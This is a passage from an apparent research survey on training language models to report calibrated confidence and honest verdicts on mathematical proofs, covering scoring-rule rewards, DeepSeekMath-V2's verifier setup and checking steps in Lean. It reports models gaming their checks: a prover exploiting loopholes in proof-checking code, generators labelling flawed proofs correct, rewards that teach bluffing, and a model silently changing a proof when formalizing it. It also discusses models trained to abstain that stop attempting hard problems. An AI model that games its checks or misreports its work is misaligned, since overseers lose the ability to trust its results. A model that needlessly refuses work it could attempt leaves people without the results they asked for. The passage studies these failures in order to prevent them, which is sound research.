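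Public benchmarks also reward guessing. Of ten popular benchmarks that Kalai and colleagues reviewed, nine, including two sets of mathematics problems, gave no credit for "I don't know". If two models know the same things and only one of them guesses when unsure, that one gets the higher score. Adding a few tests for honesty wouldn't change this, so Kalai and colleagues want the main benchmarks to be scored differently.

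They propose a penalty for errors. The question states a threshold t, a right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer loses t/(1 − t) points. If the model's answer has probability p of being right, its expected score is

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t) = (p − t)/(1 − t).

This is positive only when p is greater than t, so the model should answer only when its confidence is above t. The penalty is 1 point for a threshold of 50%, 3 points for 75% (the paper prints 2, but its formula gives 3) and 9 points for 90%. Earlier versions of the American SAT and other school examinations have used similar rules.

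If the penalty for a wrong answer is hidden, a model that answers more readily does best when the penalty is small, and one that abstains more readily does best when it is large. Stating the threshold t in the question lets a model adapt to it, and a tester can vary t to see whether it does. Kalai and colleagues call this adaptation behavioral calibration. The model doesn't have to state a probability, and it can do more than answer or abstain. Ideally, it gives the most useful response in which it is at least t confident. For example, if the threshold is 90% and an assistant is 60% sure of the student's limit theorem, it could offer the weaker result that the integral is at most 1 for non-negative functions.

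### A reward for accurate confidence

Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, train a model to state a confidence q with each answer. Let c be 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. The reward is correctness minus the squared error of the stated confidence:

R = c − (q − c)².

A right answer given with 90% confidence earns 0.99, and a wrong one loses 0.81. A wrong answer given with 10% confidence loses only 0.01.

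If the answer has probability p of being right, the expected reward is

p × [1 − (1 − q)²] − (1 − p) × q² = 2pq − q² = p² − (q − p)².

The last term is zero when q = p and lowers the reward otherwise, so the best report is the true probability, which gives an expected reward of p². At p = 0.6, the expected reward is 0.36 for an honest report, 0.27 for a claim of 90% and 0.20 for a claim of certainty. Because p² rises with p, the model is also rewarded for better answers. If more work raises the chance of being right from 60% to 80%, the expected reward for an honest report rises from 0.36 to 0.64.

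Damani and colleagues note that p can reflect limited computation as well as chance. In training on mathematics, p is in effect the success rate among answers that the model can't tell apart.

The squared error is a proper scoring rule, meaning that a forecaster does best on average by stating its true probability. Not every proper scoring rule works in this reward, however. Another common one, the log score, charges −ln q for a right answer and −ln(1 − q) for a wrong one. With the log score in place of the squared error, an honest report earns

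p + p ln p + (1 − p) ln(1 − p),

which is 0 at p = 0 but about −0.19 at p = 0.5. A model can therefore earn more by writing nonsense and giving it 0% confidence than by making an honest attempt with an even chance of success. The attempt becomes worthwhile only above about 65%.

Let S(p, c) be the penalty for stating probability p that an answer is right, where c is 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong, and let λ be the bonus for a right answer. A model never gains by choosing an answer that is less likely to be right if S(p, 1) − S(p, 0) ≤ λ for every p. For the squared error, this difference is 1 − 2p, so a bonus of 1 is enough. For the log score, it is ln((1 − p)/p), which grows without limit as p approaches 0, so no bonus is large enough.

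Damani and colleagues tested this with a game in which a model sees up to five random draws from five options and predicts the next one. The model trained with the log score almost always gave an invalid answer with 0% confidence, which made it perfectly calibrated but never right. The model trained with the squared error was right 34.4% of the time, with an expected calibration error of 0.02. On ordinary factual questions, the model trained with the log score didn't collapse, though it was slightly less accurate. A reward for calibration with no bonus for right answers did cause a collapse on those questions.

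### What the reward changed

For mathematics, Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, on 15,000 problems with numerical answers. These are its average results on three sets of test problems:

| Training | Accuracy | Calibration error | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| None beyond the base model | 56.1% | 0.39 | 0.56 |
| Reward for correctness only | 72.9% | 0.26 | 0.47 |
| Correctness minus squared error | 72.7% | 0.10 | 0.67 |
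| Correctness only, plus a separate confidence classifier | 72.9% | 0.10 | 0.78 |

The reward for correctness seems to have improved calibration only by raising accuracy toward a stated confidence that was always near 100%. With an AUROC of 0.47, the stated confidence was no use for telling right answers from wrong ones. Adding a squared-error term to the reward fixed much of this with almost no loss of accuracy. But a separate classifier trained on the finished model's right and wrong answers was equally well calibrated and better at ranking right answers above wrong ones. The main advantage of the combined reward is that it doesn't need a second large model.

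The model also wrote a short analysis of its doubts before giving the number. On mathematics, these analyses stayed generic and often didn't refer to any particular step. This is unsurprising, because the reward depended only on the answer, the number and the format. To get more specific analyses, the team first trained the model on 500 analyses written by a stronger model. Calibration on mathematics improved further, but accuracy on other subjects fell from 50.9% to 43.8%, partly because the model began putting arbitrary numbers in the answer field. An extra line in the prompt brought accuracy back to 49.8%.

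Models can also learn to state confidence without reinforcement learning. In *Verbalized Confidence Triggers Self-Verification*, Jang, Choi and colleagues (2025) had small models answer each grade-school problem ten times, then trained them to state the share of right answers as their confidence. For a 3-billion-parameter Llama model, the calibration error fell from 0.207 to 0.057 on new problems of the same kind and from 0.473 to 0.178 on harder competition problems. The model also began to write longer answers and recheck its work when its confidence was low, although the training had covered only the confidence figure.

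This method gives every attempt at a problem the same label, whether the attempt is right or wrong. If seven of ten answers are right, all ten are labeled 70%. The model therefore learns something closer to P(IK), its chance of solving the problem, than to P(True), the chance that a particular answer is right.

Reinforcement learning has a different weakness, which *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) describes. The model learns only from the confidence values it happens to state during training. If it reports 95% confidence in every response to a problem, the scores can show which answers were right, but not that reporting 40% would have scored higher. A model that starts out very overconfident may need some other intervention before the reward can correct it.

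*Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* (2026) proves that calibration and accuracy can also conflict during training. Suppose a model is overconfident on average, but its more confident answers are right more often. An update that makes the confident answers less common would improve calibration but lower accuracy, and one that makes them more common would do the reverse. This is compatible with the result that honesty and accuracy are both rewarded, because that result compares finished reports, whereas the conflict is about the direction of a single update.

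### One reward for many readers

The squared-error reward for a stated probability is the threshold reward averaged over thresholds. Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning*, first tried training with thresholds directly. They gave Qwen3-4B, another small open model, a random threshold t with each problem and penalized errors by t/(1 − t). The model's refusals hardly depended on the threshold, and it refused too often even at t = 0, where wrong guesses carried no penalty.

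They then had the model state a confidence q, and considered a reader who accepts its answer only if q is at least t. This reader's reward is 1 for a right answer, −1 for a wrong one and 2t − 1 for no answer, which again makes answering worthwhile only above t. Averaging over all thresholds from 0 to 1 gives

- for a right answer, q + (q − q²) = 2q − q²;
- for a wrong answer, −q + (q − q²) = −q².

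These are the rewards that Damani and colleagues use, since 1 − (q − 1)² = 2q − q². Training with the squared error therefore prepares a model for readers whose tolerance for error varies, with thresholds spread evenly between 0 and 1. If more readers had thresholds near 0 or 1, the same calculation would give a different scoring rule.

Wu and colleagues tested their models on BeyondAIME, a set of 100 very hard competition problems with whole-number answers.

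| Model | Accuracy | AUROC | Calibration error | Gain from abstaining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, rewarded for correctness only | 36.1% | 0.786 | 0.560 | 0.101 |
| Qwen3-4B, squared-error reward | 39.5% | 0.902 | 0.177 | 0.802 |
| GPT-5, asked for its confidence | 68.0% | 0.706 | 0.160 | 0.207 |

The last column measures how the ratio of right to wrong answers changes when the model abstains below various confidence thresholds instead of answering everything. It is a logarithm, so the small model's 0.802 means that abstaining multiplied the ratio by about 2.2, compared with 1.2 for GPT-5. Another version of the small model, which multiplied together its confidence in separate steps, did slightly better at 0.806. GPT-5 still solved far more problems and had a slightly lower calibration error. It had no special training for this task, so the comparison shows what training can add to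 a small model, not that small models generally judge themselves better.

### Finding the doubtful step

A single confidence figure doesn't show which steps are most likely to be wrong, so Wu and colleagues also had the model state its confidence in each step of its solution. They had labels only for the final answer, so to train the model they had to combine the step figures into one. How they combined them affected what the model learned.

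If the combined figure is the product of the step probabilities, a wrong ten-step solution can have 80% on every step and still get 11% overall. The reward for this forecast is high, although the step figures don't show where the error is. If the combined figure is the minimum, at least one step has to drop to 11% to give the same overall figure. When GPT-5 judged the individual steps, the model trained with the minimum had an AUROC of 0.788 and a calibration error of 0.258, compared with 0.741 and 0.311 for the product. The gain from abstaining on single steps was also larger, at 0.301 compared with 0.183. The product correctly combines step probabilities that are already accurate, but training with it doesn't force a model to make them accurate.

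Even the better figures are still poor, and the reward used in training depends only on the final answer. The false claim about n² + 1 in the divisibility argument leads to the right answer, 30, so this reward would teach a model to be confident in the claim.

The team also looked at the critic, a second network that some training methods use to predict the eventual reward. Its predictions were the best calibrated of all at the end of a solution, with an error of 0.061. They were less helpful in the middle of a solution, because they dropped when the reasoning ran into a contradiction but not at the earlier mistake that had caused it.

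Wang, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *Process Supervision of Confidence Margin for Calibrated LLM Reasoning*, train on the difference in confidence between good and bad points in the same solution. Their method has three parts:

1. They cut the model's reasoning off at several points and have it answer immediately, several times at each point. The share of right answers is that point's success rate.
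2. A probe learns to predict this rate from the model's activations.
3. The model earns 1 for a right final answer or −1 for a wrong one, plus a small multiple of the margin. The margin is the probe's average prediction at points with a success rate of at least one half, minus its average at the other points.

The reward doesn't train the probe. If it did, the margin alone would favor predictions of 0 and 1, which would be badly calibrated. The probe learns from the measured success rates using a log score, which is safe here because the probe doesn't choose the answers. The reward favors reasoning in which the probe can distinguish promising points from unpromising ones.

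On five sets of mathematics problems, the method had an average calibration error of 0.091 and an accuracy of 61.8%. A reward for correctness alone gave 0.130 and 62.1%, and the squared-error reward gave 0.189 and 61.0%. That last comparison is uneven because it compares the model's stated confidence with a probe's output. In a fairer test, where every version used the same kind of probe, the calibration error on the 2025 AIME was 0.317 with a squared-error term at the final answer only, 0.171 with the term at intermediate points and 0.123 with the margin.

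Before any reinforcement learning, the model with a probe already had an average calibration error of 0.101, but its accuracy was only 54.3%. The margin therefore helps mainly by letting accuracy rise without making calibration worse. Like Math-Shepherd's automatic labels, the success rate behind the "right" and "wrong" points measures whether a partial solution is promising, not whether its steps are valid.

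### DeepSeekMath-V2

All these methods need a final answer that a program can mark. In *DeepSeekMath-V2*, Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025) trained a model to write proofs and judge them honestly. They built the reward in stages.

To train the verifier, the team collected 17,503 contest problems, had an earlier model write proofs, and asked experts to score a sample of them. A complete and rigorous proof scored 1, a sound proof with minor errors or omitted details scored 0.5, and a fundamentally flawed one scored 0. The verifier reads a proof, describes its faults and predicts the score. If it predicts s′ and the experts gave s, its reward is 1 − |s′ − s|.

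With this reward, a verifier could earn the full reward by predicting the right score and inventing faults to justify it. So experts also graded the verifier's analyses, and the team trained a meta-verifier to predict those grades, then multiplied the verifier's reward by the meta-verifier's grade. The average grade of the analyses rose from 0.85 to 0.96 with no loss of accuracy in the scores, although the meta-verifier itself did this grading.

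**The generator.** A third model learned to write proofs, with the verifier's score as its reward. When Shao and colleagues asked it to write a proof and assess it in the same response, it tended to call the proof correct even when the verifier easily found flaws. They therefore added the self-assessment to the reward. The generator writes a proof, an analysis of the proof and a score s′ for it. If the response follows the required format, the reward is

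0.76 × s + 0.24 × (1 − |s′ − s|) × m,

where s is now the verifier's score for the proof and m is the grade for the generator's analysis. If the analysis gets full marks (m = 1), the possible rewards are:

| Verifier's score for the proof | Generator says 0 | Generator says 0.5 | Generator says 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (flawed) | 0.24 | 0.12 | 0 |
| 0.5 (minor faults) | 0.50 | 0.62 | 0.50 |
| 1 (complete) | 0.76 | 0.88 | 1 |

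A flawed proof earns a reward of 0.24 if the generator reports the flaw and 0 if it labels the proof correct. A complete proof earns at least 0.76 however the generator labels it, so the generator can't gain by writing flawed proofs and reporting the flaws. It does best by finding and fixing its errors before it answers. Huang and Yang's prompt also asked models not to present incomplete solutions as complete, but here the reward supports that instruction.

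As the generator improves, its errors become harder to find, so the verifier needs new examples. The team ran the verifier many times on each new proof and had the meta-verifier check any faults reported. A proof got the lowest score that enough confirmed analyses supported, or a 1 if no run found a genuine fault. The remaining proofs went to experts or were left out. In the last two rounds of training, this procedure replaced human labels entirely.

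The finished model, given a lot of computation for each problem, solved five of the six problems at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad. It also scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam, an undergraduate competition in which the best human score was 90. Shao and colleagues report that when the model did not fully solve a problem, it typically identified the real faults in its proof. They don't say how often it still called a flawed proof correct.

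*AdvancedMathBench* later used the same idea to train a verifier, rewarding it when its explanation agreed with the experts'. A proof passed only if the verifier accepted it in all eight separate readings. The verifier scored 82.1 on a version of F1, well above GPT-5.5.

### Honest verdicts without probabilities

The term 1 − |s′ − s| rewards accuracy, but it isn't a proper scoring rule. Suppose a proof will turn out to be either complete, with probability p, or fundamentally flawed. If the generator could report any number q between 0 and 1, this term would earn it on average

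p × q + (1 − p) × (1 − q) = (1 − p) + (2p − 1) × q.

This is linear in q, so the best report is always at one end. At p = 0.6, reporting 1 earns 0.60, reporting 0.6 earns 0.52 and reporting 0 earns 0.40. The generator therefore earns the most by calling the proof correct, just as it does at p = 0.99. *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (2026) makes the same objection to another reward based on absolute error, which doesn't necessarily give a model a reason to be well calibrated.

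Using the squared error wouldn't fix this by itself. The generator can give only three scores, and at p = 0.6 the squared error would make 0.5 the best one. But in this system 0.5 means "sound, with minor faults", not "either complete or worthless, and I can't tell which". A proper reward would require the generator to report the probability separately from the score.

DeepSeekMath-V2 therefore learns to give honest verdicts, but not calibrated probabilities. If it is 60% sure of each of 100 such proofs, it should call all of them correct, even though about 40 will be flawed. Its written analysis may still mention the doubtful step, which would help a reader more than the score does.

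### Errors that the verifier misses

In the generator's reward, s is the verifier's score, which can be wrong. Suppose a proof contains a real error that the verifier has missed, so that s = 1. A generator that reports the error and gives itself 0 receives a reward of 0.76, and one that says nothing receives 1. Reporting an error therefore lowers the reward by 0.24 when the verifier has missed the error, and raises the reward by the same amount when the verifier has found it.

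Training can also make such errors more common. If a verifier accepts a few flawed proofs out of every hundred, those proofs receive the same reward as valid ones, and each update makes the model more likely to write similar proofs. The average reward then rises even if the proofs aren't getting better. In *LongCat-Flash-Prover* (2026), a model trained to write proofs in Lean showed a suspicious jump in its success rate around the 80th training step. The model had found loopholes in the code that checked its proofs, and the fake proofs became much rarer after the developers repaired the reward.

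Unlike a loophole in code, a verifier's tendency to overlook some kind of error has no definite fix. If the verifier never catches the error, repeated runs don't help, so the automatic procedure labels the proof 1 and the next verifier learns to treat such proofs as correct. Shao and colleagues found that their automatic labels agreed well with expert judgment, but the few proofs on which the labels and experts disagree are the most likely to cause problems.

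*Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) studies this problem in a simple setting where the right answers are known. A model has to make a series of replacements, and the verifier checks only the last pair in its answer. Answers with earlier mistakes can therefore earn the same reward as correct ones, and more training on that reward can't teach the model to favor the correct ones. The paper proposes auditing some responses for full correctness and using the results to correct the training. For proofs, experts would audit a sample, preferably including some that the verifier passed easily.

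The most direct way to teach a model to bluff is to reward claims that nobody checks. In *Honesty Is a Race* (2026), a model earns a reward for declaring a statement derivable, even if the declaration is false and comes with no certificate. Requests for proofs can have the same effect. If a model can easily earn a reward by writing "Here is a proof" but must find a counterexample to be rewarded for one, training favors looking for a proof even when the statement is false.

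### Vague proofs and needless refusals

A verifier can identify a false statement more easily than a missing one. The student's assistant wrote that dominated convergence justifies exchanging the limit and the integral, and a checker who knows the theorem can ask for the dominating function g. If the assistant had written "by standard convergence arguments", the checker would have no particular theorem to check. A verifier that rejects a proof only when it can name an error would reward this vagueness.

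The scoring rules for DeepSeekMath-V2 partly prevent this. Severe omissions score 0, and the generator must prove any result it uses, even if it cites a paper. But a minor omission scores 0.5. If the generator isn't sure how to justify a step, it can write a false justification, admit that the proof is flawed, and earn 0.24. If it instead leaves the justification out and admits this, it earns 0.62 if the verifier treats the omission as minor. The reward may therefore favor omitting a justification over writing a false one, although a reader could learn more about what went wrong from the false one.

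Rewards for abstention can cause the opposite problem, in which a model stops attempting hard questions. Some methods give 1 point for a right answer, 0 for a wrong one and something in between for "I don't know". Damani and colleagues tried this with half a point for abstaining. On factual questions the model's calibration error was 0.31, compared with 0.03 for the squared-error reward, because it had learned only whether its confidence was above 50%. They also warn that such a model may stop exploring. If it has a 10% chance of solving a problem, an attempt earns 0.1 points on average and abstaining earns 0.5, so it may never make the attempts it could have learned from.

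This would be a serious loss for open problems. The model that Khaitan and colleagues tested solved nine of 87 conjectures. A well-calibrated model with the same ability, trained to refuse below 50%, might have declined to try most of the nine. Abstention does much less harm if the model still works on the problem and then reports that it has no proof. The squared-error reward allows this, because a failed attempt incurs no penalty at a stated confidence of 0% and a penalty of only 0.0025 at 5%.

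### From short answers to proofs

Most of the evidence that training improves calibration comes from small models and questions with short answers, and the improvement is smaller on unfamiliar questions. Damani and colleagues trained a model on mathematics, and its calibration error was 0.10 on mathematics and 0.25 on other subjects, still much better than the 0.49 of the model rewarded only for correctness. Wang and colleagues trained a different model on mathematics with the squared-error reward, and its calibration error was 0.517 on a set of graduate-level science questions.

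Wu and colleagues describe calibration as a skill that transfers between subjects. They tested their mathematics model on SimpleQA, a set of obscure factual questions, and its calibration error fell from 0.821 before training to 0.459 after. Its AUROC rose from 0.561 to 0.704, so its confidence better distinguished correct answers from incorrect ones. But the model answered only 5.8% of the questions correctly, and an error of 0.459 means that its confidence was still far too high.

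A model trained on numerical answers learns to predict whether its answer is right. This skill is little help with proofs, because a request for a proof usually supplies the conclusion and the model has to judge the argument instead. Damani and colleagues chose problems with numerical answers because errors in automatic marking had made training unstable, and marking proofs is much less reliable than marking numbers.

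In principle, their reward would also work for proofs. The calculation holds for any outcome that is either right or wrong, so c could be an expert's verdict on a whole proof. But reinforcement learning needs a very large number of verdicts, and few experts have time to supply them. A verifier could supply them instead, but the model would then learn to report the probability that the verifier accepts its proof. The verifier in the earlier example passes 95% of valid proofs and 30% of flawed ones. A proof with a 60% chance of being valid therefore has a 0.6 × 0.95 + 0.4 × 0.30 = 69% chance of passing, and the model would learn to report 69%. Anyone who knew both pass rates could convert that figure back to 60%, but only while the rates stayed the same, and training against the verifier tends to raise the pass rate for flawed proofs.

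## Testing a model's honesty against proof assistants

A model trained against another model's verdicts learns what the other model will accept. A proof assistant such as Lean is much harder to fool, and it can check a single step as well as a whole proof. So if an assistant gives each of its steps a 90% chance of being valid, we could in principle use Lean to check whether about 90% of them are. How well this works depends on what Lean has verified when it accepts a step, and on how we handle the steps it can't settle.

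### What Lean's kernel checks

In Lean, the statement of a theorem is a type, and a proof is an object of that type. People and models usually write proofs with tactics, which are commands that replace a goal with simpler goals until nothing is left to prove. The tactics build the proof object, and a small program called the kernel then checks that the object has the required type. The check is the same whether the proof came from an expert or from a model that was guessing.

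In Lean, a user can leave a proof incomplete by writing "sorry", and the file will still compile, with a warning. According to the Lean manual, "sorry" uses an axiom that can prove anything, so a theorem that depends on it has no proof yet.

Users can also add their own axioms. If someone added the axiom that limits and integrals can always be exchanged, Lean would accept the student's false limit theorem. With that axiom and the tents, a user could prove that 0 = 1, and from that prove anything. Lean's *Axioms* explains that the software tracks which axioms each proof uses so that people can audit them. Ordinary mathematics in Lean needs only three standard axioms.

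An assumption written into the theorem itself doesn't appear in that list. A theorem that begins "suppose this limit and integral can be exchanged" uses no unusual axioms and is true, but it doesn't answer the student's question.

The kernel can also have bugs. In July 2026, Lean fixed one that let a malicious program make the kernel accept a proof of any statement (Lean, 2026). The independent checker nanoda didn't have this bug, but Ramana Kumar, who discovered the bug in Lean, showed that a single proof could exploit both that bug and a separate one in nanoda. People are unlikely to write such a proof by accident, but a model rewarded in training for passing the check might well find one.

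### The right proof of the wrong theorem

According to the Lean manual, even Lean's basic check depends on the formal statement having its intended meaning. In Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), the mathematician Kevin Buzzard shows how easily this condition can fail. His example states that aⁿ + bⁿ ≠ cⁿ for all natural numbers a, b, c and n with n ≥ 3. This looks like Fermat's Last Theorem, but it is false because Lean's natural numbers include 0, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. Lean accepts the statement as well-formed even though it can't be proved. Other mistakes turn a hard problem into an easy one, and Lean then accepts the proof as well.

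Errors in translating problems into formal statements can be common. Rivin (2026), in *From 67% to 97%*, tested an automated prover called Aristotle on 823 problems from a classic book on analysis. It produced a complete, compiling proof for 97.6% of them, but only 67.3% of the formal statements had the right meaning. Bourigault, Ji and colleagues (2026), in *Risk-Controlled Lean-as-Judge for Natural-Language Mathematical Reasoning*, used a smaller translation model and got a Lean proof of some answer for 28% of a set of competition problems. In their audit, only about 43% of those proofs were faithful to the problem. The rest proved something irrelevant or trivial, such as X = X.

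Checking a statement can take a lot of reading. Buzzard notes that the formal classification of finite simple groups, which the company Axiom announced in October 2026, relies on about 5,600 lines of crucial definitions. He had met nobody who claimed to have carefully checked the definitions of the sporadic groups, the 26 exceptional cases. He thinks the best evidence that the statement is right is that Axiom's system proved it, presumably because a misstated classification would probably be false. *A dataset of formalised theorem statements from the Annals of Mathematics* (2026), by contrast, instructs an AI auditor to treat an unexpectedly simple proof or disproof as a sign of mistranslation.

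*ProofVMM* (2026) summarizes Buzzard's tests for a Lean proof. The formal statement should match a trusted one, the code should compile cleanly, the theorem proved should be exactly the target, and an independent kernel should accept the proof. Of the 290 theorems in OpenAI's October release that came with Lean code, Buzzard found about 38 whose code didn't state the paper's main theorem. OpenAI hadn't claimed that it did. One paper claims a proof of Lech's conjecture, open since 1960, but its Lean file proves only Corollary 5.4. An assistant that reports a Lean check should therefore name the result that Lean checked. *What Has Actually Been Proved?* (2026) describes a tool that matches each claim in a paper to a theorem in its Lean code.

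### When the formal proof departs from the prose

A proof in ordinary prose can be wrong even when the formal theorem is exactly right and Lean accepts a proof of it. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (October 2026) demonstrate this in *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation* with the polynomial p(x) = x³ − x² − x + 1, which is never negative for x ≥ −1. They gave ChatGPT a false proof based on the factorization (x − 1)(x + 1)² and asked it to write that argument in Lean. ChatGPT used the correct factorization, (x − 1)²(x + 1), without flagging the change, and Lean accepted the result.

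This happens because models usually revise their Lean code until it compiles, using the prose proof as a guide, and nothing tests whether the code still follows the prose. If the prose contains an error, the model can get the code to compile only by departing from the prose.

Bastounis and colleagues found similar departures in OpenAI's proof about the Navier–Stokes equations. One estimate in the paper controls m derivatives of a function using m + 4 derivatives of another, while the closest Lean theorem needs m + 5 and is therefore weaker. For an estimate involving pressure, the Lean code proves a different bound by a different argument. Bastounis and colleagues accept that the Lean code shows the theorem to be correct, and they don't claim that the paper's proof is wrong. They argue that the code doesn't verify the paper's lemmas and intermediate steps, which still need ordinary review.

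*Does the Proof Prove It That Way?* (2026) explains that Lean is designed to treat any two proofs of the same proposition as equal. To find out whether formal proofs followed Euclid's reasoning, the team had to add five further conditions, which scripts and human experts check.

Translating a Lean proof into prose has the same problem. The written proof in *Resolution of Erdős Problem #728* (Sothanaphan, 2026) is such a translation, and Sothanaphan marks a lemma that the Lean file uses but the written argument doesn't need. Without such notes, a reader could assume that Lean had checked the printed argument line by line.

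Bastounis and colleagues also argue that resolving the ambiguities in mathematical prose is, in general, harder than the halting problem, so no program can do it for every text. Their argument concerns the worst case; a person can still compare one step of a proof with one line of Lean, and testing a model's confidence requires only comparisons of that size.

### A test of confidence in each step

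Such a test has to formalize the individual steps as well as the theorem. It could work like this:

1. The model writes its argument in numbered steps and gives the probability that each step is valid if the earlier ones are. The tester stores these figures before any checking begins.
2. A different model translates each step into a formal statement that the step's conclusion follows from what the proof has established so far.
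3. Someone who hasn't seen the confidence figures compares each formal statement with the original step and rejects any that changes its meaning.
4. A prover tries both to prove and to refute each remaining statement, with the same time limit for every step.
5. The tester compares the stored probabilities with the results.

The examples used so far would give a mixture of results:

| Step | Likely result | Reason |
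|---|---|---|
| n⁵ − n = (n − 1)n(n + 1)(n² + 1) | Proved | Routine algebra |
| If 5 does not divide n, then 5 divides n² + 1 | Refuted | n = 1 |
| The limit and the integral can be exchanged | Refuted | The tents |
| The same exchange, for functions bounded by 10 | Proved | The prover finds g = 10 |
| "The result follows by standard arguments" | Open | No definite statement to translate |

The prover filled the gap in the fourth step, so the test counts the step as valid. To test whether the assistant's own justification is adequate, we would have to limit the prover to the theorems the step cites and to routine calculation.

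A false step also invalidates the test of later ones. If later steps assume the false claim that 5 divides n² + 1 whenever it doesn't divide n, their assumptions contradict one another. Anything follows from a contradiction, so Lean could prove every later step, even the false ones. The tester should stop at the first refuted step or replace it with a correct one before going on.

No existing benchmark seems to do all of this, though several do parts of it. *TCSAlgBench* (2026) records a model's confidence before any evaluation, for 398 problems in theoretical computer science. But it collects only one figure per proof and compares it with a verifier's verdict. Its separate Lean test covers 221 statements. *LeanSide* checks the steps of prose proofs in Lean, but it is a tool for people and doesn't score a model's confidence. FaithSieve comes closest on translation and checking but also omits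 the confidence figures.

### Steps that stay open

Suppose a model gives 100 steps a confidence of 0.9 each, and Lean proves 70, refutes 5 and leaves 25 open. Between 70% and 95% of the steps are valid, depending on how many of the open ones are. Since 0.9 lies within this range, we can't yet tell whether it was too high. It would be exactly right if 20 of the 25 open steps were valid.

The Brier score is just as uncertain and could be anywhere from 0.05 to 0.25. The convenient ways of avoiding the problem contradict one another:

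| Treatment of the open steps | Apparent share valid | Apparent verdict on 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| Leave them out | 70 of 75, or 93% | Slightly too low |
| Count them as invalid | 70 of 100, or 70% | Much too high |
| Count them as valid | 95 of 100, or 95% | Too low |

The test is more conclusive when the model states very high confidence. If the model had given each step 0.99, the 5 refutations would have shown that this was too high for these steps, even if the other 25 were all correct.

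*PaperFormalizer* (2026) describes a system that formalizes research papers with their authors' help. For a paper on neural causal models, the system proved 20 of 29 results and refuted two that could not be repaired. The counts alone don't show whether the other seven are sound, so the share of sound results could be anywhere from 69% to 93%.

The open steps can't be assumed to be valid as often as the others, because they are not a random sample. Lean can't prove an invalid step that someone has translated faithfully, so every such step ends up refuted or open. Suppose 85 of the 100 steps are valid, and Lean proves 70 of those and refutes 5 of the 15 invalid ones. The 25 open steps are then 15 valid and 10 invalid, so only 60% are valid, compared with 93% of the steps that Lean settled.

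The bias can also go in the opposite direction. A valid step may remain unsettled because Mathlib, Lean's community-maintained library, lacks the definitions needed to state it, or because the prover ran out of time. *CAM-Bench* (2026), a set of applied mathematics problems, shows a clear gap between models' success at informal proofs and at Lean proofs, and attributes much of it to the demands of Lean's syntax and library. Steps from well-covered subjects such as algebra will therefore be overrepresented among the settled steps, and a model may be much better calibrated on those subjects than on newer fields.

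Bourigault and colleagues' system sampled many answers to each problem and looked for one that Lean could prove. When coverage was high, meaning that proved answers made up most of the sample, the leading proved answer was right 96% of the time, compared with only 20% when coverage was low. In the other cases, Lean's proof was valid, but the translation had turned a wrong answer into a different statement that happened to be true.

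Experts can narrow the range by grading a random sample of the open steps. Suppose we had 1,000 steps in the same proportions, and experts graded 50 of the 250 open ones and found 30 valid. The estimate for all the steps would be 70% + 25% × 0.6 = 85%, with a 95% interval from about 81% to 88%. That is enough to conclude that 0.9 was too high.

### FaithSieve

*FaithSieve* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence that Lean can help check prose proofs step by step. The system looks for the first error in a proof. It splits each written step into smaller inferences and records what the proof has established before and after each one. A language model then rates how suspicious each inference looks. The system selects the earliest suspicious inference, and a few of those before it, for closer checking.

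It turns each chosen inference into an explicit claim. If the proof divides into cases, for example, the claim might be that the cases cover every possibility. A model writes the claim in Lean, and another check scores how faithful the translation is:

faithfulness = √(premise score × conclusion score) × overall score.

Each score lies between 0 and 1. Suppose a translator added "every fₙ is bounded by 10" to the student's exchange of limit and integral. Lean could then prove the claim, but the premise score should fall because the original had no such bound. With a premise score of 0.5, a conclusion score of 1 and an overall score of 0.6, faithfulness would be about 0.42. The system revises a low-scoring translation and discards it if its score doesn't improve.

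If a claim passes, a prover has ten minutes to try to prove it if it looked sound, or refute it if it looked wrong. The result is "passed", "refuted" or "inconclusive", and running out of time counts as inconclusive. A language model then combines this evidence and identifies the first faulty step, if there is one.

Wang and colleagues tested the system on 350 olympiad-style problems in algebra and number theory and 200 university-level problems. GPT-4o had written the proofs, and doctoral students in mathematics had marked the first error in each flawed one. These are the results with GPT-5.4:

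| Result | GPT-5.4 alone | With FaithSieve |
|---|---|---|
| Olympiad: first error located exactly, or proof correctly passed | 72.3% | 81.4% |
| Olympiad: valid proofs wrongly rejected | 33 of 153 | 14 of 153 |
| Olympiad: flawed proofs wrongly accepted | 8 of 197 | 8 of 197 |
| University: first error located exactly, or proof correctly passed | 75.0% | 84.5% |
| University: flawed proofs wrongly accepted | 4 of 70 | 6 of 70 |

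FaithSieve was much better at accepting valid proofs and finding the right step, but it didn't accept fewer flawed proofs. The 9-point gain is therefore less reassuring than it sounds for a reader who mainly worries about false proofs.

The team also removed parts of the system to see what each contributed. Without Lean and the arithmetic checks, accuracy on the olympiad set was 73.4%. With Lean but a relaxed faithfulness test, which let through proofs of the wrong claims, accuracy was 70.9%, lower than without Lean and lower than for GPT-5.4 alone.

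Even with the full faithfulness test, the system accepted 13 of the 20 formal statements that two experts judged unfaithful in a review of 135. Some had extra assumptions, some had weaker conclusions and some were trivial. These 13 made up 11% of all the statements the system accepted. If the same share of the 70 proofs in the earlier example proved the wrong statement, about 8 steps would return to the open group, and the range would widen to between 62% and 95%.

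FaithSieve would need some changes before it could measure calibration. It sends fewer than a third of the inferences for close checking and picks the ones that look suspicious, so the sample isn't representative. It also used about 125,000 tokens per problem, 137 times as many as asking GPT-5.4 directly.

### Certificates for the open conjectures

In their study of 100 conjectures, which found overconfident forecasts, Khaitan and colleagues used Lean to establish which conjectures the model had solved. They produced 13 Lean files totaling about 13,000 lines. None contains a "sorry", and the main theorems rest only on Lean's three standard axioms.

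Much of geometric analysis doesn't yet exist in Mathlib. It has no varifolds, for example, which are generalized surfaces used to study soap films and similar shapes. Where a proof needed a missing fact, the team added it to the theorem as a named hypothesis, with a note explaining what it stood for. The certificates for several of the harder results are therefore conditional. They confirm the analytic core of the argument but assume a few geometric facts. The counterexamples are essentially unconditional, because each file defines a specific object and proves every claim about it.

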